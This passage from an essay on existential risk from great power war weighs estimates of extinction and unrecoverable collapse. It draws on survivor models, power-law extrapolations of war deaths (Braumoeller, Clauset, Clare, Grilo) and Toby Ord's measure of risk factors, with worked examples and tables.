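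With a lasting pathogen, isolation would protect a small band from infection, but the band would also need to meet others if it was below the minimum viable population. Rodriguez accepts that groups might avoid each other for years out of fear. She expects a disease that spreads between people to die out when it runs out of new hosts, after which contact could resume. Waiting would not work for a pathogen that survived in soil, water or animals.

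Survivors might also go on fighting. Rodriguez expects most of the violence to stop once there is enough food for those who remain, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Commenters objected that people also fight for revenge, and that groups that both want peace may still attack out of fear of each other. Both motives are plausible after a war that has killed billions. But scattered bands with ordinary weapons would struggle to kill everyone, so continued fighting seems more likely to delay recovery than to cause extinction.

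These considerations support a weaker conclusion than the figure of 1 in 4,600 does. Extinction after such a war still looks less likely than not, but the risk depends mainly on a few shocks that nobody can estimate well. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, takes a similar position. Rodriguez lists him among the experts who do not expect the population to fall below the viable minimum, but he commented that the chance of extinction is still non-negligible.

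### Reasons to expect a recovery

Rodriguez deliberately left stagnation out of her study. Her figures would be the same whether the 800,000 survivors rebuilt industry within two centuries or their descendants never did.

The philosopher William MacAskill takes up that question in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A Happier World, a video series that summarised his chapter on collapse, describes a disaster that kills 99% of humanity and leaves 80 million people, about the world's population in 2500 BC. The survivors would be much better placed than people were then, because they would have buildings, tools and machines that they could take apart and copy, and a great deal of written knowledge. Some would probably be engineers or chemists. The video concludes that they would probably reindustrialise, though it might take centuries to get back to today's level.

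They would also have better crops than any ancient society. One of Rodriguez's commenters argued that survivors should be compared with the farmers of preindustrial Europe, who supported dense populations with ploughs and crop rotation and without long supply chains. Survivors would have potatoes and other crops from around the world, and could reuse metal that had already been mined. Another commenter warned that without artificial fertiliser and pesticides, modern varieties might do worse than traditional ones. Survivors might then have to breed hardier plants again, which would be slow but possible.

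Past disasters give some reason to think survivors would recover. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of its buildings. A bank reopened within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade. Europe's population took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, but the plague did little to slow the continent's technological or economic development.

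The people of Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help them, but after a worldwide collapse there would be no undamaged country to send food or steel. According to the video, no historical collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's population. The recoveries are good evidence that people rebuild after severe local destruction, but much weaker evidence that they would after losing 99% of humanity.

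Rome is a more ambiguous case. Its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell. An observer four centuries after the fall could reasonably have called the city's decline permanent, and would have been wrong. Long stagnation is therefore poor evidence that a collapse is unrecoverable. By the same reasoning, a few promising decades would not prove that survivors were on course to rebuild industry.

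### Reasons to doubt it

Survivors would probably need fuel to reindustrialise. Factories can make solar panels and wind turbines because an industrial economy supplies them with metals, chemicals and power. People starting again would find it much easier to burn coal. But earlier generations have mined much of the coal near the surface, and reaching the rest may require machinery that survivors could not yet build.

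Dartnell examined the problem in a 2015 essay, *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* MacAskill (2022) called it the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of, and noted its conclusion that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. The strength of this argument depends on how much accessible coal is left when the war happens. A small population would need far less coal than today's world does, so any accessible deposits that remained, even modest ones, could last a long time.

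Lost skills are a second obstacle. Rodriguez discusses the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked hunting techniques that the local Inuit had used for millennia. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked, and found nearly all of it, or close substitutes. That is reassuring about survival, but survival handbooks do not cover industrial skills such as running a steelworks.

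Industry also depends on large numbers of people doing specialised work, so the dispersal that protects people from extinction in the survivor model could keep them from rebuilding, at least until their numbers grew and they began to trade. Eighty isolated groups of 10,000 are hard to wipe out, but each might need almost all of its adults to produce food. A single group of 800,000 could support many more specialists but would be much more exposed to one disaster.

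A damaged climate would make recovery harder. The cooling after a nuclear war would end within years, but the warming that people have already caused would continue. MacAskill thinks warming is unlikely to cause a collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that richer countries could adapt and that temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics. After a collapse there would be no rich countries, but the milder effects in temperate regions would still help survivors substantially, because they could settle where farming remained possible.

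A rebuilt civilisation might also collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining the level of technology at which a civilisation could again cause its own collapse. Each attempt to rebuild also uses up resources, which makes the next one harder.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated repeated collapses in ten imagined futures, each lasting 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation uses up a stock of resources while its technology grows by a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for a set period, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. The depletion rate and that fraction had the most consistent effect on the results.

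One of these futures describes a farming society under tight ecological limits. With Blanco and colleagues' central values, it runs out of resources after 240 years, lies dormant for 100, and then has enough resources for only 24 more years before it collapses again. It repeats this cycle of dormancy and brief activity until the thousand years are over, and is active for about 38% of the time. Each collapse destroys four-fifths of its technology. Working through the equations shows that its technology never regains its starting level after the first collapse, and that its later peaks settle at less than a fifth of that level.

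Blanco and colleagues count a society as active whenever it has resources left, so this one "recovers" every time, even though it has stagnated in the sense that matters for humanity's potential. The model cannot establish how likely such a future is, because its creators chose most of the values by reasoning about each scenario instead of fitting them to historical data. It also restarts every civilisation automatically after the dormant period, so it assumes that survivors would rebuild, which is the point in question.

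### The same war on either side of the line

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely. In a comment on the video about MacAskill's book, he wrote that neither can be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. If a bad system then became permanent, the result would be lock-in, even though industry had returned.

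The arguments for recovery seem stronger than those against it, particularly if tens of millions survive. People would have a very long time to rebuild, and they would know that industry was possible. But the case for recovery rests on analogies with much smaller disasters, and it is weaker if fewer people survive or less accessible fuel remains.

If a war left 80 million people alive, two people could agree on the number of deaths and still classify the war differently. Someone who expects the survivors to rebuild would call it a global catastrophe, the worst in history but not an existential one. Someone who believes that industry cannot restart without easily mined coal, and that too little is left, would call it an extinction-level conflict. The same war could even be classified differently if it happened a century later, after people had burned the remaining coal.

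The disagreement also affects estimates of direct risk, because Clare and others count a war from which civilisation never recovers as a direct cause of catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 2% chance of a war that leaves 80 million survivors. One thinks there is a 1% chance that the survivors would never rebuild, and the other thinks it is 50%. The first would put the direct risk from unrecoverable collapse at 1 in 5,000, and the second would put it at 1 in 100.

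## What past wars say about the chance of an extinction-level one

Some researchers estimate the chance of an extinction-level war by extrapolating from the sizes of past wars rather than modelling weapons and harvests. This avoids guessing how a future war would be fought, but it relies on assumptions about wars far larger than any on record. These researchers count a war as extinction-level only if it kills everyone, so their estimates leave out unrecoverable collapse.

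### How a power law works

Most wars are small and a few are enormous. The Correlates of War dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed about 8,000 soldiers, but the average is 334,000, and World War II accounts for more than half of all the battle deaths. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme cases are this much larger than typical ones and still occur fairly often. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

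A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵅ, where α is called the density exponent. If α is 1.5, a war that kills exactly one million soldiers is about 32 times less likely than one that kills exactly 100,000, because 10 to the power 1.5 is about 32.

But forecasters want to know the chance of a war of at least a given size. There are ten times as many possible death tolls between one million and ten million as between 100,000 and one million, which offsets part of the fall. Dividing 32 by 10 gives about 3, so wars at least ten times as large are only about three times rarer. In general, the chance of a war of at least size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵅ⁻¹, where α − 1, the tail exponent, is 0.5 in this example.

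Confusing the two exponents leads to large errors. Eight billion battle deaths is about 480 times the World War II figure. If a war has reached the World War II figure, using 1.5 as the tail exponent would make its chance of also reaching eight billion about 480 times too low.

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found in the mid-twentieth century that wars became about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Under a power law, the factor of three is the same at every size, so it applies both to the step from 10,000 deaths to 100,000 and to the step from 800 million to eight billion.

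### Extrapolating to eight billion deaths

In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to the Correlates of War data. He estimated that any one war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as World War II and about a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion battle deaths.

The exponent of 1.53 gives almost the same answer. Roughly half of the wars in the dataset passed the 7,061 threshold, and eight billion is about 1.1 million times that number. Raising 1.1 million to the power −0.53 gives about 0.0006, and half of that is 0.0003.

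Wars between states have broken out about once every two years. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, calculated that if that rate continues, Braumoeller's estimates imply about a 1.2% chance of an extinction-level war by 2100. Over a full century, with about 50 wars, the chance would be 1.5%.

A 2018 paper by Aaron Clauset, who also led the 2025 study, leads to a similar result. It estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years. Clauset did not extend the estimate to extinction, but on his curve a war eight times larger would be about a third as likely, or about 1.7% per century.

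This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from fitting the same kind of curve to the same wars. They also depend heavily on the exponent. Clare and Martin reviewed six papers and a book, whose density exponents ranged from 1.35 to 1.74. The table shows the effect of changing only the exponent in the calculation above.

| Density exponent | Chance that one war reaches eight billion battle deaths | Chance over 50 wars |
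|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 1 in 260 | 17% |
| 1.46 | 1 in 1,200 | 4% |
| 1.53 | 1 in 3,200 | 1.5% |
| 1.60 | 1 in 8,600 | 0.6% |
| 1.74 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.08% |

The three middle rows cover only the margin of error that Clauset and colleagues give for their exponent, but the risk still varies by a factor of seven across them.

The frequency of war matters less, since halving the number of wars roughly halves the risk. In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) asked whether major wars have become rarer since 1945. Great powers fought about two wars per century over the previous five centuries, which implies a 2% chance of war each year. At that rate, the chance of having no such war in the 77 years after World War II was only 21%. Clare began with 65% confidence that the risk had not changed and lowered this to 35% because of the long peace. After allowing for the possibility that war had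 become less likely, he put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%.

### Where the curve might bend

The data do not require a power law. In 2009, Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman compared it with four other distributions and found no reason to prefer it for wars. One alternative that also fitted was the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a war's size follows a bell curve. With a lognormal, each tenfold increase in size eventually reduces the probability by more than the last. The two curves can look almost identical for wars up to the size of World War II but give very different chances of extinction. Only two of the seven works that Clare and Martin reviewed tested any alternative to a power law.

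That is a good reason to distrust the 1.5% figure, but it does not make the risk negligible. Someone who gives the power law only a 10% chance of being right, and thinks the danger is close to zero otherwise, should still put the risk over a century at about 0.15%. Clare also gives the power law some extra weight because Braumoeller offered a theory of why war sizes would follow one, and Clare has not seen a comparable argument for the other curves.

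Another objection is that a power law has no upper limit, whereas a war cannot kill more people than exist. If the density exponent is below 2, the power law implies that the average size of a war is infinite. With an exponent of 1.53, half of the estimated 3 in 10,000 chance of extinction comes from wars that would kill more than about 30 billion people.

One could treat these impossible wars as wars that would keep growing until nobody was left, in which case they all count as extinctions and the estimate stands. Or one could discard the part of the curve beyond eight billion deaths. The chance of a war killing everyone would then be zero, and the chance of one killing at least 90% of humanity would be about 1 in 56,000 per war. The historical data cannot show which approach is right, because that depends on whether anything would keep a war going, or keep its effects spreading, after most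 people were dead.

### Would the fighting stop first?

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of the population. Clare himself has made similar points, saying that leaders would have an overwhelming reason to end the fighting before everyone died and that a conventional war on that scale would be extremely hard to organise. He also finds it hard to imagine how World War II could have gone on to kill every farmer in Australia.

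Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the largest wars are rarer than a power law would predict. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that governments can manage only so many allies, weapons and fronts at once. But they reached this result by comparing the whole dataset with just thirteen of the largest wars, and Clare and Martin were not fully convinced by either explanation.

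If wars had such a brake, their intensity should tend to fall once they became large. Clauset and colleagues looked for this in yearly battle deaths from 299 civil wars and 22 interstate wars between 1946 and 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an "escalation factor", so a factor of 2 means that deaths doubled.

Large increases in annual deaths were about as common as equally large decreases. In each further year of fighting, there was roughly a 10% chance that annual deaths would at least double, and a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more. Civil wars that were killing more than about 500 people a year tended to become less intense the next year, but large interstate wars did not.

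Clauset and colleagues then simulated wars by drawing a length, a number of first-year deaths and a series of escalation factors from the historical record. For civil wars, the simulated sizes closely matched the real distribution. When they held each war's intensity constant, the simulation produced too few medium-sized civil wars.

They had too little yearly data to do the same for interstate wars, so they adapted the civil war model. They used the shorter durations of interstate wars, multiplied first-year deaths by 20 and removed the tendency of large wars to calm down. The adapted model came fairly close to matching the sizes of real interstate wars since 1823, but produced too few of the very largest. The match improved when they drew two escalation factors for each year, which let wars escalate faster. A version without escalation failed to produce large interstate wars.

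The study therefore offers a plausible explanation for the heavy tail and some evidence against the idea that states lose the will to fight as a war grows. But its interstate escalation factors come from only 18 wars, none of which came close to World War II. The researchers also adjusted the interstate model until it matched, and report that other adjustments work too. States that keep fighting when 100,000 soldiers die in a year might behave very differently after losing half their people.

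### Old wars and modern weapons

About a third of the wars in the dataset began before 1900. Clare doubts that we can learn much about modern wars from those fought with cannons and horses, and thinks that relying on these older wars makes the estimate too low. The armies in the Paraguayan War, for example, could not have killed everyone on Earth, however determined their leaders had been.

Clare and Martin considered nuclear missiles, biological agents and military AI, and found no strong reason to think that technology still prevents a war from causing extinction. These technologies also weaken the argument that leaders would stop fighting in time. A pathogen can keep spreading after a ceasefire, and fast autonomous weapons might leave little time to negotiate one.

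Clare and Martin's argument shows at most that an extinction-level war is possible. It gives no reason to think that the last tenfold increase, from 800 million deaths to eight billion, would be only three times less likely than the previous one. Since a nuclear war with today's arsenals would very probably leave survivors, the argument also relies mainly on engineered pathogens and on weapons that nobody has built yet. They leave open whether political or logistical limits would stop a war before it killed everyone.

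Modern weapons could also make war less likely. Clare gives a simple model in which nuclear weapons make a great power war *x* times deadlier but *y* times rarer. If *y* is larger than *x*, they reduce expected deaths. He thinks both numbers might be around ten. But a weapon that makes it possible for the first time for a great power war to kill everyone raises the risk of extinction, even if it makes war much rarer.

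The data also exclude civilian deaths, so a war could cause extinction with fewer than eight billion battle deaths. With an exponent of 1.53, lowering the extinction threshold to four billion battle deaths makes the estimated risk about 1.4 times as high. Lowering it to two billion, in line with World War II's ratio of total deaths to battle deaths, roughly doubles the risk. Switching to another plausible exponent could change the risk much more.

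### Grilo's far lower estimate

Vasco Grilo used much the same historical data and estimated the chance of extinction at about 1 in 16 trillion per year. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* averages this figure with a higher one.

Grilo measured combatant deaths in each year as a share of the world's population. He argued that total deaths per war can mislead, because people keep having children during a war. A war that killed eight billion people over a hundred years would not necessarily cause extinction, and the world's population grew during both world wars. In the worst year on record, combatant deaths were 0.15% of the world's population. If civilians make up half of all deaths, as he assumed, a war would have to be more than 300 times as deadly as that year's fighting to kill everyone within a year.

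He fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest 10% of years from 1816 to 2014 and kept the 100 that fitted best. His preferred estimate of the probability of extinction is the median of the 100 estimates they produced.

Grilo's data also do little to settle the risk, because two types of curve that matched them almost perfectly, by his measure, gave very different answers. The best-fitting power law gave a risk of about 1 in 8,200 per year, almost exactly the same as Clare's 2022 estimate. The generalised Pareto, a family of curves that includes the power law but can also have an upper limit, gave exactly zero. Since the power-law estimates are so close, the choice between yearly shares and deaths per war cannot explain why Grilo and Clare disagree so much. They disagree mainly because Clare relied on one type of curve and Grilo took the median of many.

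A commenter argued that Grilo should have used the mean, because when several models fit about equally well, each has some chance of being right, so one that gives a high risk should raise the overall estimate even if most of the others give almost none. The mean of Grilo's 100 distributions is 0.13% per year, about 20 billion times the median. Grilo replied that the mean lets a few extreme models outweigh the rest, and that medians have done better than means at combining forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus.

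The commenter is right in principle, because the curves are competing models of the same wars and even a small chance that a dangerous one is correct matters a great deal. But Grilo's mean implies a 12% chance of extinction per century, which is hard to believe. Averaging only makes sense if each model deserves similar weight, and appearing in a software library is a poor reason to give a curve 1% of the weight. Clauset, who commented on a draft, warned that Grilo's measure of fit is unreliable for heavy-tailed data. He thought the calculations were useful thought experiments but that nobody should trust them for the most extreme wars.

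Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high and that he should have allowed for other distributions, but he thought Grilo's was far too low. He argued that World War II was so large partly because new weapons and global connections had made larger wars possible, and that technology has since raised the potential size of wars further. He also pointed out that the years of a long war are not independent of each other, and he could not reconcile 1 in 16 trillion with a world of nuclear arsenals, biological research and military AI.

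Grilo answered that his number was only a starting point, and he accepted that people might raise it a great deal because of modern weapons. But he thought they would need extraordinary evidence to raise it enough to give a war a decent chance of causing extinction. He noted that the share of humanity killed in conflicts has shown no clear trend over six centuries, even though weapons have become far more powerful. He also argued that Clare's original figure implied about a 15% chance of extinction if a war killed 10% of humanity in a year, which he considered far too high. Clare agreed that 15% seemed high, though "perhaps not ludicrously" so, and suggested that his own estimate might have been about ten times too large.

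Grilo's starting point is useful only if future wars resemble past ones closely enough. The same method, applied to deaths from asteroids in the past 200 years, would put the danger from asteroids at almost zero even if several large ones were on course for Earth. The method suits wars better, because the worst ones have killed a measurable share of humanity. But a war fought with an engineered pathogen might have as little in common with the wars in the dataset as a large asteroid has with a small meteorite. If there is even a one in a million chance per century that such a war happens and kills everyone, the risk is more than a hundred thousand times Grilo's figure.

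### Clare's range for direct risk

In his 2023 80,000 Hours profile on great power conflict, Clare replaced his single estimate with a range, putting the chance of an extinction-level war this century at between 0.025% and 1%. He explained in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* that he thought he had overestimated this risk in 2022, although other ways for war to cause an existential catastrophe partly offset the overestimate.

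The lower figure comes from adding up possible causes. 80,000 Hours had estimated a 0.01% chance that nuclear weapons would directly cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Clare attributed half of that, 0.005%, to escalation in a major war. He then assumed the same figure for each of four other causes: biological weapons, AI, unforeseen weapons, and conventional war. The five add up to 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

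Only the nuclear figure is based on an estimate. Clare guessed that the biological risk was similar but said it could be higher. Toby Ord puts the overall existential risk from engineered pandemics at about thirty times the risk from nuclear war. If the same ratio held for biological and nuclear weapons used in war, the biological risk would be 0.15%, and the total would be about 0.17%.

The upper figure comes from Braumoeller's extrapolation. Clare thought 1.5% per century was too high, mainly because leaders would have strong reasons to stop, so he lowered it to 1%, though he did not calculate the reduction. If his 2022 estimate was ten times too high, as he later suggested to Grilo, the risk would be about 0.1%, which is well inside the range.

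Clare then doubled both ends of that range, estimating a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly does serious damage to humanity's long-term future. The doubling accounts for wars that leave survivors but permanently change the course of civilisation. He reasoned that a war killing at least 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing eight billion, in line with Richardson's rule, but that its long-term effects are much less certain. He guessed that these differences roughly cancel out.

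If wars of that size were the only source of the added risk, about half of those that left survivors would have to do permanent damage. That seems too high, given that Clare expects humanity to rebuild eventually. But smaller wars could contribute too, because he also counts lasting changes in which countries and values dominate the world. A dictatorship that made its power permanent would count towards his 2%, even if the war it won was not an extinction-level conflict. Clare's range leaves out the chance that a war leads to catastrophe indirectly, for example by ending cooperation that might have prevented someone from deploying a dangerous AI system.

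## What an existential risk factor is, and how to measure one

Estimating the indirect risk from war means measuring how much war raises existential risk through other causes. Toby Ord proposed a way to measure existential risk factors in *The Precipice*. He uses the term for anything that raises existential risk, whether or not it could also cause an existential catastrophe directly. War can therefore be a risk factor and also pose a direct risk.

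### An idea from public health

Ord borrowed the idea of a risk factor from researchers who measure the global burden of disease. They divide the world's ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking contributes to several of the diseases on their list of causes, but it is not on the list because it is not itself a disease.

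People who study existential risk usually divide it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord suggested also asking how far total existential risk would fall if great power war were ruled out for the coming century. He guessed that it would fall by about a tenth, and he expected that states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

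He recommends looking for risk factors among things that put humanity, or its ability to make good decisions, under stress. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* collects his examples, which include global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. He adds that even the threat of such events could do harm by causing discord or panic.

The opposite of a risk factor is an existential security factor, which lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. Ord's examples include strong institutions for avoiding existential risk and peace between the great powers, and he thinks education and prosperity may also qualify. Peace between the great powers is the absence of great power war, so counting both as factors would count the same effect twice.

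Almost anything that is good for society might be a security factor. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this makes the concept dangerous, because people who care about existential risk might drift into work that everyone already considers important and neglect specific dangers that hardly anyone works on. Estimating the size of each factor helps somewhat by showing which ones are trivial. But even a very large factor can be a poor thing to work on if so much else affects it that one person's efforts make almost no difference.

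### Ord's measure

Ord measures a risk factor by taking total existential risk and subtracting what it would be if the factor were at its minimum. If X is an existential catastrophe and *f* is the level of the factor, then:

contribution of the factor = P(X, with *f* at its present level) − P(X, with *f* at its minimum)

The attributable risk of great power war is the amount by which existential risk would fall if the chance of such a war went from its present level to zero. This includes war's direct risk, because ruling out war would also rule out any extinction that a war would have caused.

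The result is a probability of existential catastrophe, so one can compare it directly with the risk from asteroids or pandemics. Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. A tenth of that is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. By comparison, he thinks the risk from all natural causes cannot be much higher than 1 in 10,000 per century. He guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, and puts the chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000.

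A factor can reach this size without making any single danger much worse. Ord suggested that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. The same reasoning applies to war. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so a factor responsible for a tenth of both would contribute 1.3 percentage points. A factor responsible for a tenth of all natural risk would contribute about a thousandth of a percentage point.

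The measure works best when less of the factor always means less risk. Ord says that variables which raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another may need more complex treatment. Economic growth, for example, might make a poor world safer, while faster growth in an already rich world might bring dangerous technologies sooner. The minimum of such a variable is not its safest level, so the subtraction would not show how much risk people could remove.

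### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the existential risk over a century is 15% without a great power war and 20% with one, and that the chance of a war is 33%. The total risk is then 0.67 × 15% + 0.33 × 20%, or 16.65%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 imaginary centuries.

| | Centuries | Centuries that end in existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| With a great power war | 3,300 | 660 |
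| Without one | 6,700 | 1,005 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,665 |
| Total if war were impossible | 10,000 | 1,500 |

Ruling out war prevents 165 catastrophes, so the attributable risk is 1.65 percentage points, or about a tenth of the total.

About 40% of the catastrophes (660 of 1,665) happen in centuries with a war. Without war, 15% of those 3,300 centuries would still have ended in catastrophe, which accounts for 495 of the 660. War is responsible for the other 165, so blaming it for all 660 would overstate its contribution by a factor of four.

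Nobody can abolish great power war, so it is often more useful to know how much a small reduction in its likelihood would lower existential risk. In the example, each percentage point off the chance of war lowers existential risk by 0.05 percentage points, so reducing the chance from 33% to 30% would lower it by 0.15 points. This assumes that all great power wars are equally dangerous. If diplomacy mostly prevents the smaller ones, the same reduction in the chance of war would lower existential risk by less.

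The example's total and attributable risk almost match Ord's, but this does not support his guess, because very different inputs can give the same answer. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a new great power war at about one in three over roughly the next 30 years. If that rate held for a century, the chance would be about 74%, and a war would need to add only about 2.3 points of existential risk to produce Ord's figure. With a 33% chance of war, it would have to add 5 points. So we can't tell from his figure of a tenth how dangerous he thinks any one war would be. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the book's estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability.

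Ord's button also seems to remove more than the example does, because his tenth appears to cover international tension as well as war. He described the Cold War as perhaps a "cold example" of the kind of war he meant, and the benefits he expects depend on states knowing that there will be no war, since governments that still feared one would keep building weapons. The example's 15%, by contrast, is an average over all centuries without a war, including tense ones in which rival states arm themselves for decades.

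### When the shares add up to more than the whole

Ord points out that the contributions of different risk factors overlap and need not add up to the total. Suppose the total existential risk is 10%, and 7 percentage points of that come from an engineered pathogen. A state would release the pathogen only during a war, and it would spread worldwide only if countries had stopped cooperating on public health. Ruling out war would remove all 7 points, and so would maintaining that cooperation. War and the breakdown of cooperation are therefore each responsible for 70% of the total risk, so their contributions add up to 140%.

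Both figures are correct, because each describes what would happen if only that factor disappeared. They can't be added together, because preventing both the war and the breakdown would still remove only 7 points. For the same reason, war can be responsible for 70% of the risk while everything else is responsible for more than 30%. Factors also overlap with the risks on an ordinary list, since a pandemic that begins in a war could count under either heading.

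The shares can also add up to less than the whole. Suppose that a war and a peacetime arms race are both certain, and that either would be enough to make some state deploy a weapon that kills everyone. Ruling out only one of them would save nobody, so each has an attributable risk of zero, even though ruling out both would save everyone. A low attributable risk for war could therefore mean that war is fairly harmless, or that something else would do the same damage without it.

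### Whether war is the cause

Even if existential catastrophe is more common in centuries with a war, the war may not cause it. Distrust between states makes war more likely and also encourages them to hide accidents and rush new weapons into service. A century with a war is more likely to be a distrustful one, and the distrust would still be dangerous without the war. If distrust accounted for three of the five extra points of risk in the worked example, preventing war would remove only 0.66 points instead of 1.65.

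The wording of the thought experiment therefore matters. In the book, Ord asks how much existential risk would disappear "if you knew" that the great powers would not go to war. But learning this would also be evidence that states trusted each other, or that their leaders were unusually careful, which would lower our estimate of existential risk even if war had no effect on other risks. The button is a better test because pressing it changes the chance of war without revealing anything about what the world was already like. One still has to specify whether governments know that somebody has pressed it.

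Researchers can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing large numbers of smokers with otherwise similar non-smokers. Nobody can do this for existential catastrophes, because none has happened. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks how anyone could estimate causal effects with little or no precedent, and notes that the chapter does not address how to measure the importance of risks and risk factors. One partial answer is to write down the steps by which a war could lead to a catastrophe and estimate each one separately, which still involves guesswork but shows which guesses matter.

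### Clare's three pathways

Stephen Clare attempted this in 2022, in a model published as poppinfresh. He considered three pathways: tension that does harm without a war, a war that directly causes a catastrophe, and a war that combines with a later event. He estimated a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe due to great power war by 2100, and attributed over 99% of that risk to weapons that do not exist yet.

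Clare reasoned that technology had already transformed what war could do. The historian Ian Morris guessed that the war-making capacity of Western nations grew fifty-fold during the twentieth century. Even if that guess is five times too high, their capacity grew ten-fold. Clare had no clear view of what the next transformative weapon would be, and compared himself to a researcher in the 1930s who could not foresee the atomic bomb. He thought a state was unlikely to deliberately use a weapon that would harm everyone alive. But the weapon's effects might be worse on the battlefield than in tests, and a government losing a war might use it before anyone understood the danger.

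The table gives his separate estimates of the risk for a century with a great power war and one without. The last row is the product of the three steps, using 50% for the first and the midpoint of each range for the others.

| Step | Without a great power war | With a great power war |
|---|---|---|
| States develop transformative new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
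| This causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |
| All three happen | 0.7% | 3.2% |

Clare put the chance of a serious, direct great power conflict by 2100 at about 35%. With that figure, the midpoints give a total risk of about 1.5%, in the middle of his range. Around 0.4 points of this come from scenarios without such a war. By Ord's measure, the risk attributable to war is lower still, at about 0.9 points, because new weapons would pose a risk of about 0.7% even if war were impossible.

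The inputs are also far less certain than a range of 1% to 2% suggests. The risk given a war is 0.075% with the lowest value at each step and almost 9% with the highest. The total risk also depends on how the ranges are averaged, and is only 0.33% with the geometric mean, a common choice for quantities that vary by factors of ten or more. Clare warned that his probabilities were not very robust and that he expected some of them to change by an order of magnitude.

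The other pathways contribute very little. For nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, states would have to use them and the resulting war would have to cause a severe nuclear winter. Rodriguez had estimated an 11% chance that an exchange between the United States and Russia would cause one. Clare lowered this to about 5%, because Rodriguez had taken the disputed research on nuclear winter at face value.

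If humanity survived the war, the victor might impose its rule permanently. Clare assumed a 1% chance that a war would lead to a worldwide totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a takeover would last long enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Together these give a 1 in 10,000 chance of lock-in after a war. He noted that this risk could make some efforts to prevent war backfire. If the country that cared most about the long-term future cut its military budget to reduce tension, war might become less likely, but a worse government would be more likely to win if war broke out.

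Clare also estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a war would weaken humanity and a second disaster would then drive it extinct. He argued that few wars would leave humanity extremely vulnerable without killing everyone, and that civilisation would probably recover quickly. He noted that humanity has not come close to extinction in modern times, but that record may be a poor guide to a world full of leftover weapons and pathogens. He relied partly on Rodriguez's survivor model, which he summarised too optimistically.

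Ord is similarly sceptical of double catastrophes. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. The risk becomes large only if one disaster makes the other much more likely. A war could do this more easily than an asteroid, since it gives states a reason to build and use dangerous weapons. Clare's model already includes most of that effect under future weapons.

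Future weapons dominate his result partly because he gives them wide ranges with high upper ends. With the lowest value at each step, they would pose less than four times as much risk after a war as lock-in and a second disaster combined. They would still be the largest of these risks, but would no longer account for over 99% of the total.

### What the model leaves out

Clare began with tension but left it out of the calculation because he was too unsure of its effects. Tension makes cooperation harder. The United States and Russia, for example, reportedly held up progress towards a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. Tension also encourages risky weapons programmes, as it did during the Cold War.

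But tension may lower some risks. Countries that cooperate less may adopt a wider variety of policies, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Clare suggested that Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had followed a policy like that of the United States. Tense states may also develop better defences, which could protect people from accidents as well as attacks. If these benefits are large enough, the safest level of tension could be above zero. Tension probably does more harm than good, but Clare's model cannot settle the question. It measures tension by the chance of war, so it cannot represent a tense world that stays at peace.

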